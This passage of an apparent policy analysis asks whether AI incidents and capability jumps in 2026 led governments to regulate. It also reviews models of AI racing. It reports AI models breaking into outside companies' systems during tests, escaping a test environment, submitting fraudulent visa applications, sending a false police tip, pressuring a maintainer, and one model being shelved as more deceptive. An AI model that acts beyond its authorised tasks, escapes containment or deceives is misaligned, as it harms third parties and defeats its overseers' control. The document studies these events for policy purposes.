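| South Korean deepfake law (2024) | Scandal | About 1 month | In force |
| US Take It Down Act (2025) | Deepfakes of schoolgirls | 19 months | In force |
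| California SB 243 (2025) | Suicides of teenagers | 12 months | In force |

Rules that followed harm to a victim were not clearly faster or slower to arrive than rules that followed ChatGPT's release. The three laws that followed such harm took between one and 19 months, and the rules that followed ChatGPT took between seven and 18. The two groups differed more in their results. All three laws that followed harm to a victim are binding and still in force, but of the five results of ChatGPT's release, only China's measures and the EU's chapter are.

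This comparison starts from well-known rules, so it leaves out harms that led to little change. In March 2018, for example, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Arizona. Congress was then considering a national law for self-driving cars, but the bill expired at the end of the year without passing.

### Was ChatGPT a focusing event?

Several researchers argue that ChatGPT's launch was a focusing event, even though no disaster occurred. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the launch as a media event that turned an abstract technology into something people could see and argue about. The rise in parliamentary debate, the bills in Congress and the new state committees support this view.

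Paying attention to AI did not necessarily give politicians control over the debate or policy. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) found preliminary evidence that academics led the debate in Swedish newspaper opinion articles, while politicians stayed fairly quiet. Governments new to AI also had to rely on the expertise of large technology companies, and Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2025) argue in *Why and how is the power of Big Tech increasing* that ChatGPT's success gave these companies more power over policy.

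The main objection is that most of what ChatGPT prompted was voluntary or temporary. Biden's order has been revoked, the Bletchley Declaration was not binding, and most of the bills in Congress failed. The two lasting exceptions, in China and the EU, came from governments that already had AI rules or a draft law before ChatGPT was released. A release that draws attention to AI may therefore produce binding rules only where governments have already done most of the work on them, as the institution hypothesis predicts.

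The objection is overstated if it means that every non-binding result was a failure. Biden's order was revoked because its opponents won an election, and they might have repealed a stronger rule too. The safety institutes still exist, and the wave of concern in 2023 helped bring about the California bills. But even without ChatGPT, growing investment and better models would probably have drawn politicians' attention to AI within a few years.

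### What each kind of rule needed

Lawmakers generally made rules against a specific harm to identifiable people only after someone had been harmed. The chatbot and deepfake laws are narrow, and their supporters could point to a child whom the law might have protected. Better technology was also necessary, since schoolchildren could make convincing fake pictures only once the tools had become cheap and simple.

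The release of a more capable AI system was enough to prompt broad but weak measures. ChatGPT led to a summit, new testing institutes and an executive order, none of which required a legislature to impose costs on companies. China's measures did impose costs, but its regulator could adopt them on its own.

Some rules came about without a victim or a new AI release to prompt them. The EU proposed its AI Act after years of preparation, and the United States restricted chip exports because it feared China's military. California and New York passed their frontier laws because of expected dangers, though steady capability gains made those dangers more believable. The state laws are also the closest to what AI safety advocates want, but they passed only in a form that requires fairly little of developers.

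## How did governments respond to the AI incidents of 2026?

In 2026, AI models broke into several real companies' systems and misused government websites. The US government often responded quickly, twice within a day, but only one of its responses clearly forced an AI company to change what it was doing. That response lasted 18 days and followed the release of a powerful model that had harmed nobody.

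The table starts from events instead of rules, so it includes events that led to little government response. Unless stated otherwise, days are counted from when officials or the public learned of an event, which was sometimes months after it happened.

| Became known | Event | Type | Official response | Days | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview | Capability release | Federal Reserve and Treasury warn bank chiefs | 3 at most | No |
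| 7 April | The same release | Capability release | Executive order of 2 June asks for early access to new models | 56 | Not on companies |
| 11 June | Amazon reports a flaw in Claude Fable 5's safeguards | Capability release | Export controls, 12 June | 1 | Yes, until 30 June |
| July | OpenAI model hacks Hugging Face | Incident | House "kill switch" bill, 23 July | 22 at most | No, still a bill |
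| 28 July | "Pacing the Frontier" letter from AI employees | Other | No direct response known | – | – |
| 30 July to September | Anthropic, Meta and Google disclose break-ins | Incident | Hawley–Blumenthal letter, 15 September | 47 from the first disclosure | No |
| Early September | A researcher resigns and lab leaders call for a slowdown | Other | Senate bill blocked and White House accord signed, 29 September | About 20 | No |
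| 8 October | Anthropic reports its models' actions on government websites | Incident | White House demands incident reports, 9 October | 1 | Unclear, no penalties named |
| October | UK AI Security Institute describes an incident in its own July test | Incident | The institute's investigation | About three months from the test | No |
| 29 September | White House accord | Other | Deadlines for auditors and standards, 3 December | 65 | No |

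### Mythos and the first change of policy

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and gave it only to selected organisations because it was so good at finding weaknesses in software. Within three days, the US Federal Reserve and Treasury called in the heads of the country's largest banks to warn them. Nobody was known to have attacked a bank with the model. According to *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026), a reprinted CNBC story, the Fed then had no access to Mythos for at least three months, while other institutions began fixing their software.

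Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the administration's response. Mueller (2026), in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries*, traces his concern partly to warnings about the systems banks use to send money. The danger was specific and fell within his department's responsibilities.

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order asking AI companies to let officials examine their most powerful models for up to 30 days before release. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, treats this as a sharp change for Trump, who had revoked his predecessor's AI order. *White House to host meeting on new AI review regime* (2026) calls it an "about-face" and attributes the order to concern about Mythos. But companies can decline, and officials gained no authority to approve or block a release (Tech Times, *Trump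 AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026).

The order's content closely matched the new ability. Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the order covered cyber defence and the enforcement of cybercrime law as well as the review of new models. The capability hypothesis predicts this. The order is also consistent with the shock hypothesis, because Mythos's release demonstrated a dangerous ability and so counts as a warning shot. The order rules out the idea that the administration would act only after somebody had been hurt.

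### A phone call and a binding order

A week after the order, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with added safeguards against misuse. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found that users could get around those safeguards, and they told Anthropic.

In *The week that changed AI*, Nolan (2026) reconstructs the events that followed, based on interviews with more than half a dozen people involved. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the flaw to White House officials while talking to them about an unrelated matter. They encouraged him to tell Bessent, and he did that day. Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those from other companies.

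The next day the administration told Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw its models. The Commerce Department set a 90-minute deadline and then banned foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. Under American export law, giving a foreigner access to software can count as an export, even inside the United States. Anthropic interpreted the ban as covering the models as a whole and switched them off for everyone. The government had never before explicitly limited the release of a leading AI model.

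Anthropic called the risk minimal (Crosman, 2026, *Anthropic shuts down Mythos 5, Fable 5 due to government order*). On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restored access to Mythos for selected companies and agencies after deciding that "appropriate safeguards are in place" (Zimmermann, 2026, *US releases Anthropic's Mythos to companies after block*). The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls four days later, after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

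A flaw that had caused no known harm therefore led to the strongest federal action of the year. The friction hypothesis could explain this, because pressure had been building before Jassy's call set off the action almost by accident. Security agencies had grown uneasy as Anthropic gave more companies access to Mythos, and officials were already angry with Anthropic over a dispute about its Pentagon contract.

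Given the Pentagon dispute, officials may also have been harsh because they disliked Anthropic. The order targeted only that company, although Jassy had warned about every leading lab. But only Anthropic's model had the reported flaw, so the choice of target does not prove a grudge.

### The summer's break-ins

In July an OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during one of OpenAI's tests. On 23 July Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) adds that the Department of Homeland Security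 could order a shutdown in certain emergencies. Companies would also have to report incidents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident sparks bipartisan bill*.

The news reports *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models* (Stan, 2026) and *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) both tied the bill directly to the hack. But the idea predates the hack, since California's SB 1047, which was vetoed in 2024, also contained a shutdown requirement.

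Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, after a configuration error had connected the tests to the internet. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and *The Indian Express* reported in September that Google's Gemini had broken into three companies.

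In July, a Claude model being tested by the UK AI Security Institute targeted a real software project and pressured its maintainer. The institute found no resulting harm and published its investigation in October. It had run the test with internet access and without the model's cyber safeguards, so it was partly investigating its own decisions.

Congress responded to the break-ins with letters and questions. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, sent OpenAI 16 questions about the Hugging Face hack and planned a subcommittee investigation, according to LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. In mid-September 2026, Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote on their bill for a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems. They wrote that the incidents had "removed lingering doubts" about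 the damage AI agents could do, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. The senators had introduced the bill in September 2025, ten months before the hack.

### Warnings from inside the industry

People who worked on AI also put pressure on Washington, separately from the incidents. On 28 July more than 1,100 AI company employees signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing automated AI development. In early September an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and warned that the race to build self-improving AI could lead to human extinction. Other current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI also spoke up that week.

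Coxon's resignation may have had more effect on the Senate than the hacks did. LaCasse cites a Semafor report that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune had begun work on a bipartisan safety bill largely because of the resignation. Thune leads the Republican majority and Cruz chairs the Commerce Committee, so they could bring a bill to a vote. Sources told Semafor that the senators might introduce the bill within a week or so. On 29 September Cruz still described it as a work in progress.

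AI companies also asked for rules. On 9 September OpenAI published a plan to lobby for mandatory national safety requirements and emailed congressional offices to urge action. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown that month, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman backed him.

Trump and the House leadership refused the tech companies' request for AI regulation. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes the president as leading the opposition. On 14 September he wrote that the idea of AI taking over the world was a "HOAX". House Speaker Mike Johnson warned against smothering innovation and signalled that the House would not act before its six-week recess. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, said that "we never do anything until we have a holy heck moment".

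### One day in September

On 29 September Warner asked the Senate to pass a bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if any senator objects. The bill would have set up an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to enforce technical standards. Developers of the most advanced models would have had to give the board access 45 days before release and report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

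Cruz objected, saying that the bill gave the board and the department too much authority, that federal standards also had to address the patchwork of state laws, and that America was in a race with China. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that he also said he shared the concerns about safety. One objection was enough to block the bill, so the episode doesn't show how many senators would have voted for it. It would normally have needed 60 of the 100.

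The same day, Trump had lunch with technology executives and signed an accord with six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, was at the lunch, but Amazon is not among the six.

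*White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with companies instead of regulating them. When asked why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, Trump answered, "Because they're outstanding people." The accord, however, leaves open the possibility that turning its steps into law might make sense over time.

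### The demand for incident reports

On 8 October Anthropic told the State Department that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. The model had not broken into the department's systems, and the department processed none of the applications. A Claude model had also sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, and the police system marked the tip as spam.

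On 9 October, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force named after the administration's term for AI, said that companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair any harm. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," the task force said in a statement that Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) print in full in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, calls the directive a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI firms.

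The demand is worded like a rule but lacks the parts that would make it work as one. The statement cited no law, did not define an incident, and set no deadline beyond "immediately". It also named no penalty, as the Turkish news agency Anadolu notes in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). Warner's blocked bill had specified both the deadlines and an agency to receive the reports. The task force adopted its charter only about a week after the demand, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026).

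The government's one-day response came about five months after the first visa application, because nobody had told it sooner. Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September. The Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable". Governments can respond to an AI incident only after somebody notices and reports it, and in 2026 the company responsible usually did both.

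### What the companies changed themselves

AI companies made some of the year's most concrete changes. In April, Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from the public before any government asked it to. On 9 October, it published its report on the government websites and suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations. The suspension directly addressed the cause of several incidents, which no government response had done.

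Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

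Companies could act quickly because they didn't need anyone else's approval, and they can reverse their decisions just as easily. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Both companies also had reasons to appear careful when they made their announcements. The news about GPT-6.1 came out the day before the White House lunch, and Anthropic suspended internet access on the day the administration publicly criticised it.

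### California, Britain and the EU

California passed the binding laws of 2026 that come closest to what safety advocates wanted. By mid-September Governor Gavin Newsom had signed SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 requires a state agency to designate independent organisations that will assess the risks of new frontier models by January 2028. AB 1405 requires a public register of AI auditors by January 2029 and is meant to keep unregistered firms from selling audits the law covers.

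Legislators had introduced both bills in 2025, so the summer's incidents can't explain why the bills existed. The incidents may have made it easier for Newsom, who had vetoed a stricter bill two years before, to sign them. Neither law contains the kill switch that politicians reacting to the Hugging Face hack had asked for. This is good evidence for the institution hypothesis.

Responses outside the United States were weaker. Britain already had an institute that could investigate a misbehaving model, but the investigation led to no new rule. EU leaders held their first in-depth discussion of AI in Dublin on 13 November, and Xinhua's account of it mostly covers computing centres and Europe's technological independence. The EU had also postponed its rules for high-risk AI that year. The United States and China came closest to an international response when they agreed in September to set up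 a channel for serious AI incidents.

One reason may be that the models and the companies were mostly American. A foreign government could investigate what an American model had done, but it could not require the company to change its tests. Foreign governments also had little say when foreign users lost access to Anthropic's models overnight in June. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists as unresolved whether the American review framework allows companies to share new models with other governments.

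### Did responses follow harm, capability or lobbying?

The worst AI incidents of 2026 did not draw the largest government responses, contrary to what the shock hypothesis predicts. The break-ins at Hugging Face and other companies were among the most serious incidents, but they led only to a bill and some letters. The flaw in Fable 5 led to a binding order, although it had caused no known harm. The visa applications had no practical effect, yet they drew the firmest government language of the autumn.

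The visa applications differed from the other incidents because a model had misused the government's own website. The task force's statement called this "fraudulent use of government and other systems". How fast officials acted seems to have depended less on the size of the harm than on whether the danger touched something they were personally responsible for. Bessent's concern about payment systems fits this pattern.

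Capability gains explain government responses in the first half of the year better than crises do. The bank meeting, the June executive order and the export controls all concerned what Mythos-class models could do. But the capability hypothesis predicts a fairly smooth response in proportion to the gain. The export controls took effect overnight and ended 18 days later, although the models' hacking ability had presumably not declined. After July, the timing of official responses matched disclosures and resignations more closely than new models.

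Lobbying for binding federal rules mostly failed. OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory requirements but got a voluntary accord. No direct response to the *Pacing the Frontier* letter has been reported. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs and government power to block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but he suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one.

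David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes rules to suit itself. The suspicion is reasonable, because leading labs can afford auditors and lawyers that a small rival cannot, and a compulsory wait would also hold back competitors. However, the rules would apply mainly to the most advanced developers and would let the government stop Amodei's own training runs, so his company would give up a lot to gain an advantage. Senator Brian Schatz, by contrast, doubted that companies preparing record stock market listings would restrain themselves voluntarily.

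The industry probably influenced the form of the response. Speaker Johnson described the September accord as a statement of principles "on behalf of the industry". Jassy's phone call may have been the most effective lobbying of the year, although he does not seem to have been asking for the order that followed.

### Who could act, and how fast

The friction hypothesis fits the overall pattern best, because reaching a decision costs some bodies much more than others. Suppose, in Jones and Baumgartner's model, that an incident has a strength of 5, an agency's decision cost is 1 and that of Congress is 8. The agency responds and Congress does nothing, although both received the same signal. The 2026 responses line up by this cost:

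| Who acts | Whose agreement they need | Fastest response in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An agency using existing powers | A few senior officials | Binding order within a day |
| Members of Congress introducing a bill | Nobody else | Within 22 days |
| The president | Nobody outside the executive branch | Executive order after 56 days |
| Congress passing a law | The House, usually 60 senators, and the president | No general AI safety law by 6 December |

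The ordering has an exception, since introducing a bill took less time than issuing an executive order. But a bill can be short and have no effect, while agencies have to carry out an executive order. By 6 December, the kill switch bill was 136 days old. Lieu has since won a leadership post among House Democrats, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that he wants shutdown powers passed before the new Congress meets in January.

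Pressure on Congress to act may still be building, as it did after the first Finnish school shooting, and the next incident could lead Congress to act. One year is too short to tell whether this is happening or Congress will simply drop the issue.

The institution hypothesis explains what officials did once they decided to act. The Commerce Department could control exports but not model releases, so it responded to a faulty safeguard by banning foreigners from using Fable 5. No federal agency could require incident reports from AI companies in general, which is probably why the October demand carried no penalties. In California, finished bills were already waiting, so the governor could sign binding laws.

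### Elections, data centres, jobs and China

The midterm elections on 3 November, five weeks after the accord, also put pressure on politicians. Roll Call's account of the September meeting describes a public growing more sceptical of AI. With an election approaching, the administration might have wanted to be seen doing something. The election also slowed the government's response, because the House was away for the last six weeks of the campaign. The December deadlines came after the vote, which suggests that the administration's interest was more than electoral.

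Voters were also angry about data centres, the buildings that house AI computers. They opposed data centres in nearly all of the 41 local measures CNBC counted on the November ballot, mostly over electricity bills, water and pollution. This anger made AI firms less popular and rules for them more attractive, though it had nothing to do with models hacking companies. Fear for jobs may have had the same effect. Warner told the Senate that if it failed on safety, it might also fail on the workforce, which suggests lawmakers saw the issues as connected.

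Polls don't separate these causes. In 2025, Pew Research Center found that 50% of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI, about the same share as in 2023, and Gallup found that 80% wanted AI safety rules even if the rules slowed development. An AP-NORC poll published in October 2026 found that most adults thought AI was developing too fast. The three polls asked different questions, so they can't show whether the incidents changed anyone's mind. But the Gallup poll shows that a large majority wanted safety rules a year before the Hugging Face hack, so public opinion is a poor explanation for the timing of government responses.

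Rivalry with China both weakened and strengthened the case for regulation. Cruz and Trump used it as an argument against regulation. But the June controls barred foreigners, and officials may have thought of using export law partly because they feared foreign attackers.

### Did the warning shots move the administration?

Anyone who thinks they did can point to a quick sequence. Trump dismissed talk of an AI takeover as a hoax on 14 September and signed a safety accord 15 days later. His task force called incident reports compulsory ten days after that. On 3 December it agreed dates with the six companies, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

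| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, appoint an outside auditor, and publish a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| End of January 2027 | Bring minimum standards for the controls into force, and try to have independent board members check compliance |

A White House statement said the controls are supposed to make sure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways" (quoted in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post). That closely describes what went wrong in the summer. The shock hypothesis predicts that responses will match the most recent harm in this way.

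The other reading is that the incidents produced only promises. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's description of the accord as "nonbinding". Each company hires its own auditor, with no deadline for finishing the audit, and the board review is only an aim. The administration's largest change of direction, from leaving AI alone to asking for early access to new models, came in June. That was before officials or the public knew of any of the incidents in the table, so the incidents can explain only what the administration added afterwards.

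The word "voluntary" may understate the pressure on companies, however. Since June, every AI company has known that the Commerce Department can force a model off the market in an afternoon. Conner describes the review framework as a "de facto" licensing system, partly because a company may not feel free to refuse a request from a government that has already forced a competitor's model off the market. Outsiders cannot check how the system works. An official told CBS News, in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, that the framework was final, but the administration had still not published it by mid-October. More than two dozen advocates have asked for its release, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy has sued to get it.

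Informal pressure of this kind can be strong, but it depends on who holds office and which companies they favour. A law would have given Anthropic notice of the standard it had to meet in June and a way to appeal. For now the second reading fits the law better, because the incidents themselves have not led to any binding federal rule. Consistent with the first reading, however, the administration pays far more attention to AI safety than it did in March. The accord's first real test comes on 31 December, when it will be clear whether all six companies have hired an auditor and how the administration responds to any that have not.

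## Can a warning shot make safety policy harder to pass?

A warning shot can make safety policy harder to pass, or lead governments to adopt a poor one. With AI, the clearest problem so far is that officials misread incidents. They have ignored serious ones and built rules around whichever danger alarmed them first. In models, a warning shot can also speed up an AI race or lead to rules that reduce safety, but nobody has yet observed either.

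| How a shock can fail | What goes wrong | Has it happened with AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Racing | Developers fear losing to a rival more than they fear disaster | Not as a result of an accident |
| Absence | Safeguards prevent small accidents, so nothing warns people before a large one | No, small incidents have been common |
| Misreading | People ignore the event or miss its cause | Yes |
| Habituation | Each new event gets less attention | No clear sign |
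| Backlash | People turn against the response | Not yet, but it happened after COVID-19 |
| Bad rules | Rules cover only the latest danger, or reduce safety | Narrow rules, yes; rules that reduce safety, only in models |

### Racing despite the danger

Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that the risk of a disaster that would hurt everyone may not affect whether competitors in a race slow down.

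The model has two countries racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human cognitive work. Let V be the value of AGI, π the probability that it is safe, D the cost of a disaster to each country, I the cost of deploying first, and S the follower's share of the prize. Then

leader's payoff = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower's payoff = SπV − (1 − π)D

Each country compares leading with following. The expected cost of disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels out. Leading is better whenever

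V > I ÷ [(1 − 2S)π]

and D does not affect this condition at all. Suppose I is 10, π is 80%, D is 100 and the follower gets nothing. Each country then wants to go first once AGI is worth more than 12.5, but the leader can expect to gain from deploying it only above 37.5. Between those values, both countries rush to deploy something that they expect to make them worse off. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". If a warning shot convinces both countries that a disaster would cost 200, the first figure stays at 12.5 and the second rises to 62.5, so the dangerous range gets wider.

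A warning shot can speed up the race if each country trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. Suppose a country thinks its own AGI would be safe with 80% probability and its rival's with 75%. Going first would then also reduce the risk of disaster, so the country deploys once AGI is worth 6.25. If D doubles to 200, that threshold falls to zero, and the country would deploy worthless AGI to stop its rival from deploying a more dangerous version. Tan notes that Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman have justified their companies' work in roughly this way.

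These results depend on the strong assumptions that a waiting country cannot prevent a disaster because its rival will deploy anyway, that both countries suffer equally if AGI goes wrong, and that the winner takes nearly everything. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) questions whether winning would allow complete domination. In the example, if the follower were guaranteed 40% of the prize, both countries would wait until deployment was worthwhile for them jointly.

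Tan also assumes that a warning shot changes beliefs about how bad a disaster would be. Developers could instead learn from it that their systems are less safe than they thought. Lowering π from 80% to 40% in the first example doubles the value at which each country rushes to deploy, from 12.5 to 25. The warning shot would then cause some restraint, but far too little, because AGI would need to be worth 175 for the leader to expect a gain.

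Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to improve their AI, while safety research advances at a steady pace. A disaster would end both firms' profits, but it can happen only while the best AI is ahead of safety research. The leading firm can therefore reduce the danger by slowing down, and its rival can see this and respond.

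Fudenberg and Koh compare two equilibria, meaning patterns of behaviour in which neither firm could gain by changing course alone. In one, both firms always race. In the other, they hold back to let safety research keep up, at least when their AI development starts close to it. The risk from racing is a constant rate of disaster, h. Safety research moves at speed g, measured as a share of the fastest possible AI development. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate a, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate b.

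| Risk | Which equilibrium exists |
|---|---|
| h below (1 − g)(a − b) | Racing only |
| h between the two limits | Racing or restraint |
| h above (1 − g)a | Restraint only |

If a is 2, b is 1 and g is 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. A warning shot that raised both firms' estimate of h from 0.3 to 0.9 would make restraint possible but not certain. In the middle range, each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, so a shared scare could help by making each firm more likely to expect restraint from the other. Several AI company leaders backed a slowdown after the break-ins of summer 2026, although saying so is much easier for them than slowing down.

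The two models differ mainly in whether a player can make disaster less likely by waiting. That effect is plausible if only two or three companies are near the frontier and can observe each other, and less plausible if a rival is working in secret.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) gives some support to the idea that people in a race pay more attention to their rivals than to the danger. Pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Each unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum that varied between groups. Players chose the unsafe option about as often when the maximum was 90% as when it was 60%. They were more likely to choose it after their opponent had done so, and tended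 to choose it more when behind.

Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned the analysis of opponents' moves and race position in advance, and the effect of position was statistically weaker. Each player's risk also fell only on that player, so the experiment doesn't test Tan's argument about shared disasters. But if players respond weakly even to a private risk, a warning about a shared one may not restrain them much either.

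These studies are about developers, but safety policy also depends on legislators. A government that sees AI as a race has reason to reject rules that would slow its own companies. DeepSeek's R1 model helped turn American politicians against regulation in 2025 by showing that China was catching up, not that AI was dangerous. Senator Ted Cruz likewise cited the race with China when he blocked a safety bill in September 2026. Rivalry limited the response to that summer's incidents, but there is no sign that the incidents made the rivalry worse. Tan accepts that a warning shot could work if it led governments to make developers liable for unsafe AI or to share the prize.

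### When no warning comes, or nobody recognises it

In his early 2025 essay *Against Wake-Up Calls*, Anton Leicht doubts that a useful warning will arrive at all. Developers add safeguards as their models become more capable, and these may stop amateurs, so small harms become rare. A determined group that gets around the safeguards or steals a model could still cause a very large harm. Near-misses would not serve as warnings either, because they seldom make national news. Job losses could build up too gradually to make headlines in any single month.

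People may also fail to notice that AI was involved. After a major cyberattack, the public would first see power cuts and ransom demands, and investigators might not discover AI's role until much later. By then the government might have tightened security rules for power companies but done nothing about AI developers. Similarly, a pathogen spreads much faster than investigators can trace its origin.

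Leicht also worries that the first event to catch the public's attention could be the wrong one, such as a deepfake that causes a stock market panic. Politicians would take positions and draft laws in response, and would then be harder to persuade when a more relevant warning came. Leicht compares this to France in the 1930s, which responded to the German threat by finishing a line of fortifications that German forces went around in 1940.

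The events of 2026 contradict part of this argument. Small AI incidents have been common, and the strongest US action of the year followed a near-miss, the flaw in Claude Fable 5's safeguards. But they support Leicht's point that people can overlook a warning. Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* (2026), a newsletter article, lists several incidents that drew little response before an OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face in July:

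- In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used its coding tool to automate 80–90% of the work in several successful attacks. The story made front pages, but the main response in Washington was a congressional hearing that also covered quantum and cloud computing.
- Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies. The attacker stole hundreds of millions of records, including some about victims of domestic violence.
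- In April, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Mythos Preview had escaped from a test environment and posted on public web pages. The disclosure was deep inside a 244-page document.
- On 1 July the security firm Sysdig described what it thought was the first ransomware attack that an AI agent had carried out from start to finish.

Digital Spirits suggests that the July hack may have drawn wide attention partly because AI companies themselves stressed its importance. Anthropic had not drawn attention to the Mythos escape, and the details of the Mexican and ransomware attacks came from lesser-known security firms. The July hack was also more alarming, because OpenAI's model had found and used a previously unknown software flaw. One writer's list of incidents can't show how much each factor mattered. It does show that serious harm is not enough to get attention, since the Mexican attack did far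 more damage than the July hack but got less notice.

People can also misread an accident because their news sources may give conflicting accounts of it, and some may never hear of it. They fear different things about AI, such as unemployment, harm to children or human extinction, so an event that confirms one group's fears may mean little to another.

People can hold firmly to their existing views even after a disaster, as they have on climate change. Hurricane Helene killed more than 250 people in the United States in 2024. According to the University of Gothenburg's *Climate attitudes unchanged before and after Hurricane Helene* (2026), the hurricane changed neither people's views on climate change nor their intention to vote for politicians who favour stricter climate policy. But Americans have argued about climate change for decades, and many have not yet formed such fixed views on AI.

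Public disengagement may be a bigger obstacle to AI safety policy than political division. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* reports experiments in which political messages about AI's economic effects changed which policies people preferred but made them less willing to take political action. The messages also reduced support for the most extreme petitions. Members of both parties in Congress sponsored a bill in response to the Hugging Face hack, so they at least agreed that the hack mattered.

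### Do people get used to warnings?

Habituation would make each warning less effective than the last. Suppose every AI incident gets 30% less attention than an equally serious one before it. Each incident would then have to be about 43% more serious than the last to get the same amount of public attention.

The best recent evidence for something like this comes from a 2026 study of hurricanes. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* compared Google searches for 18 hurricanes, six each from before, during and after the COVID-19 pandemic. Public attention was significantly lower during and after the pandemic than before it. The study's explanation is that misinformation, political polarisation and the flood of information have made stories about disasters less able to draw attention.

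The fall during the pandemic could just mean people had a more urgent worry. The continued low level afterwards fits numbing better but has other possible causes. Six hurricanes per period is a small sample, and hurricanes vary greatly in how many people they affect. People may also have switched from Google to social media or chatbots for news. The study also measured searches rather than policy, and attention to hurricanes could fall without affecting building codes.

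In 2026, the July hack got more attention than the AI incidents before it, whereas simple habituation predicts less. Habituation could still have been at work if the incidents became serious enough to outweigh it. Repetition can also help reform. In Finland, a second school shooting revived a debate on gun law that had been about to stall.

### Backlash after COVID-19

A catastrophe can leave a government less able to respond to the next one. COVID-19 killed more than a million Americans, yet many of the political changes that followed weakened public health agencies.

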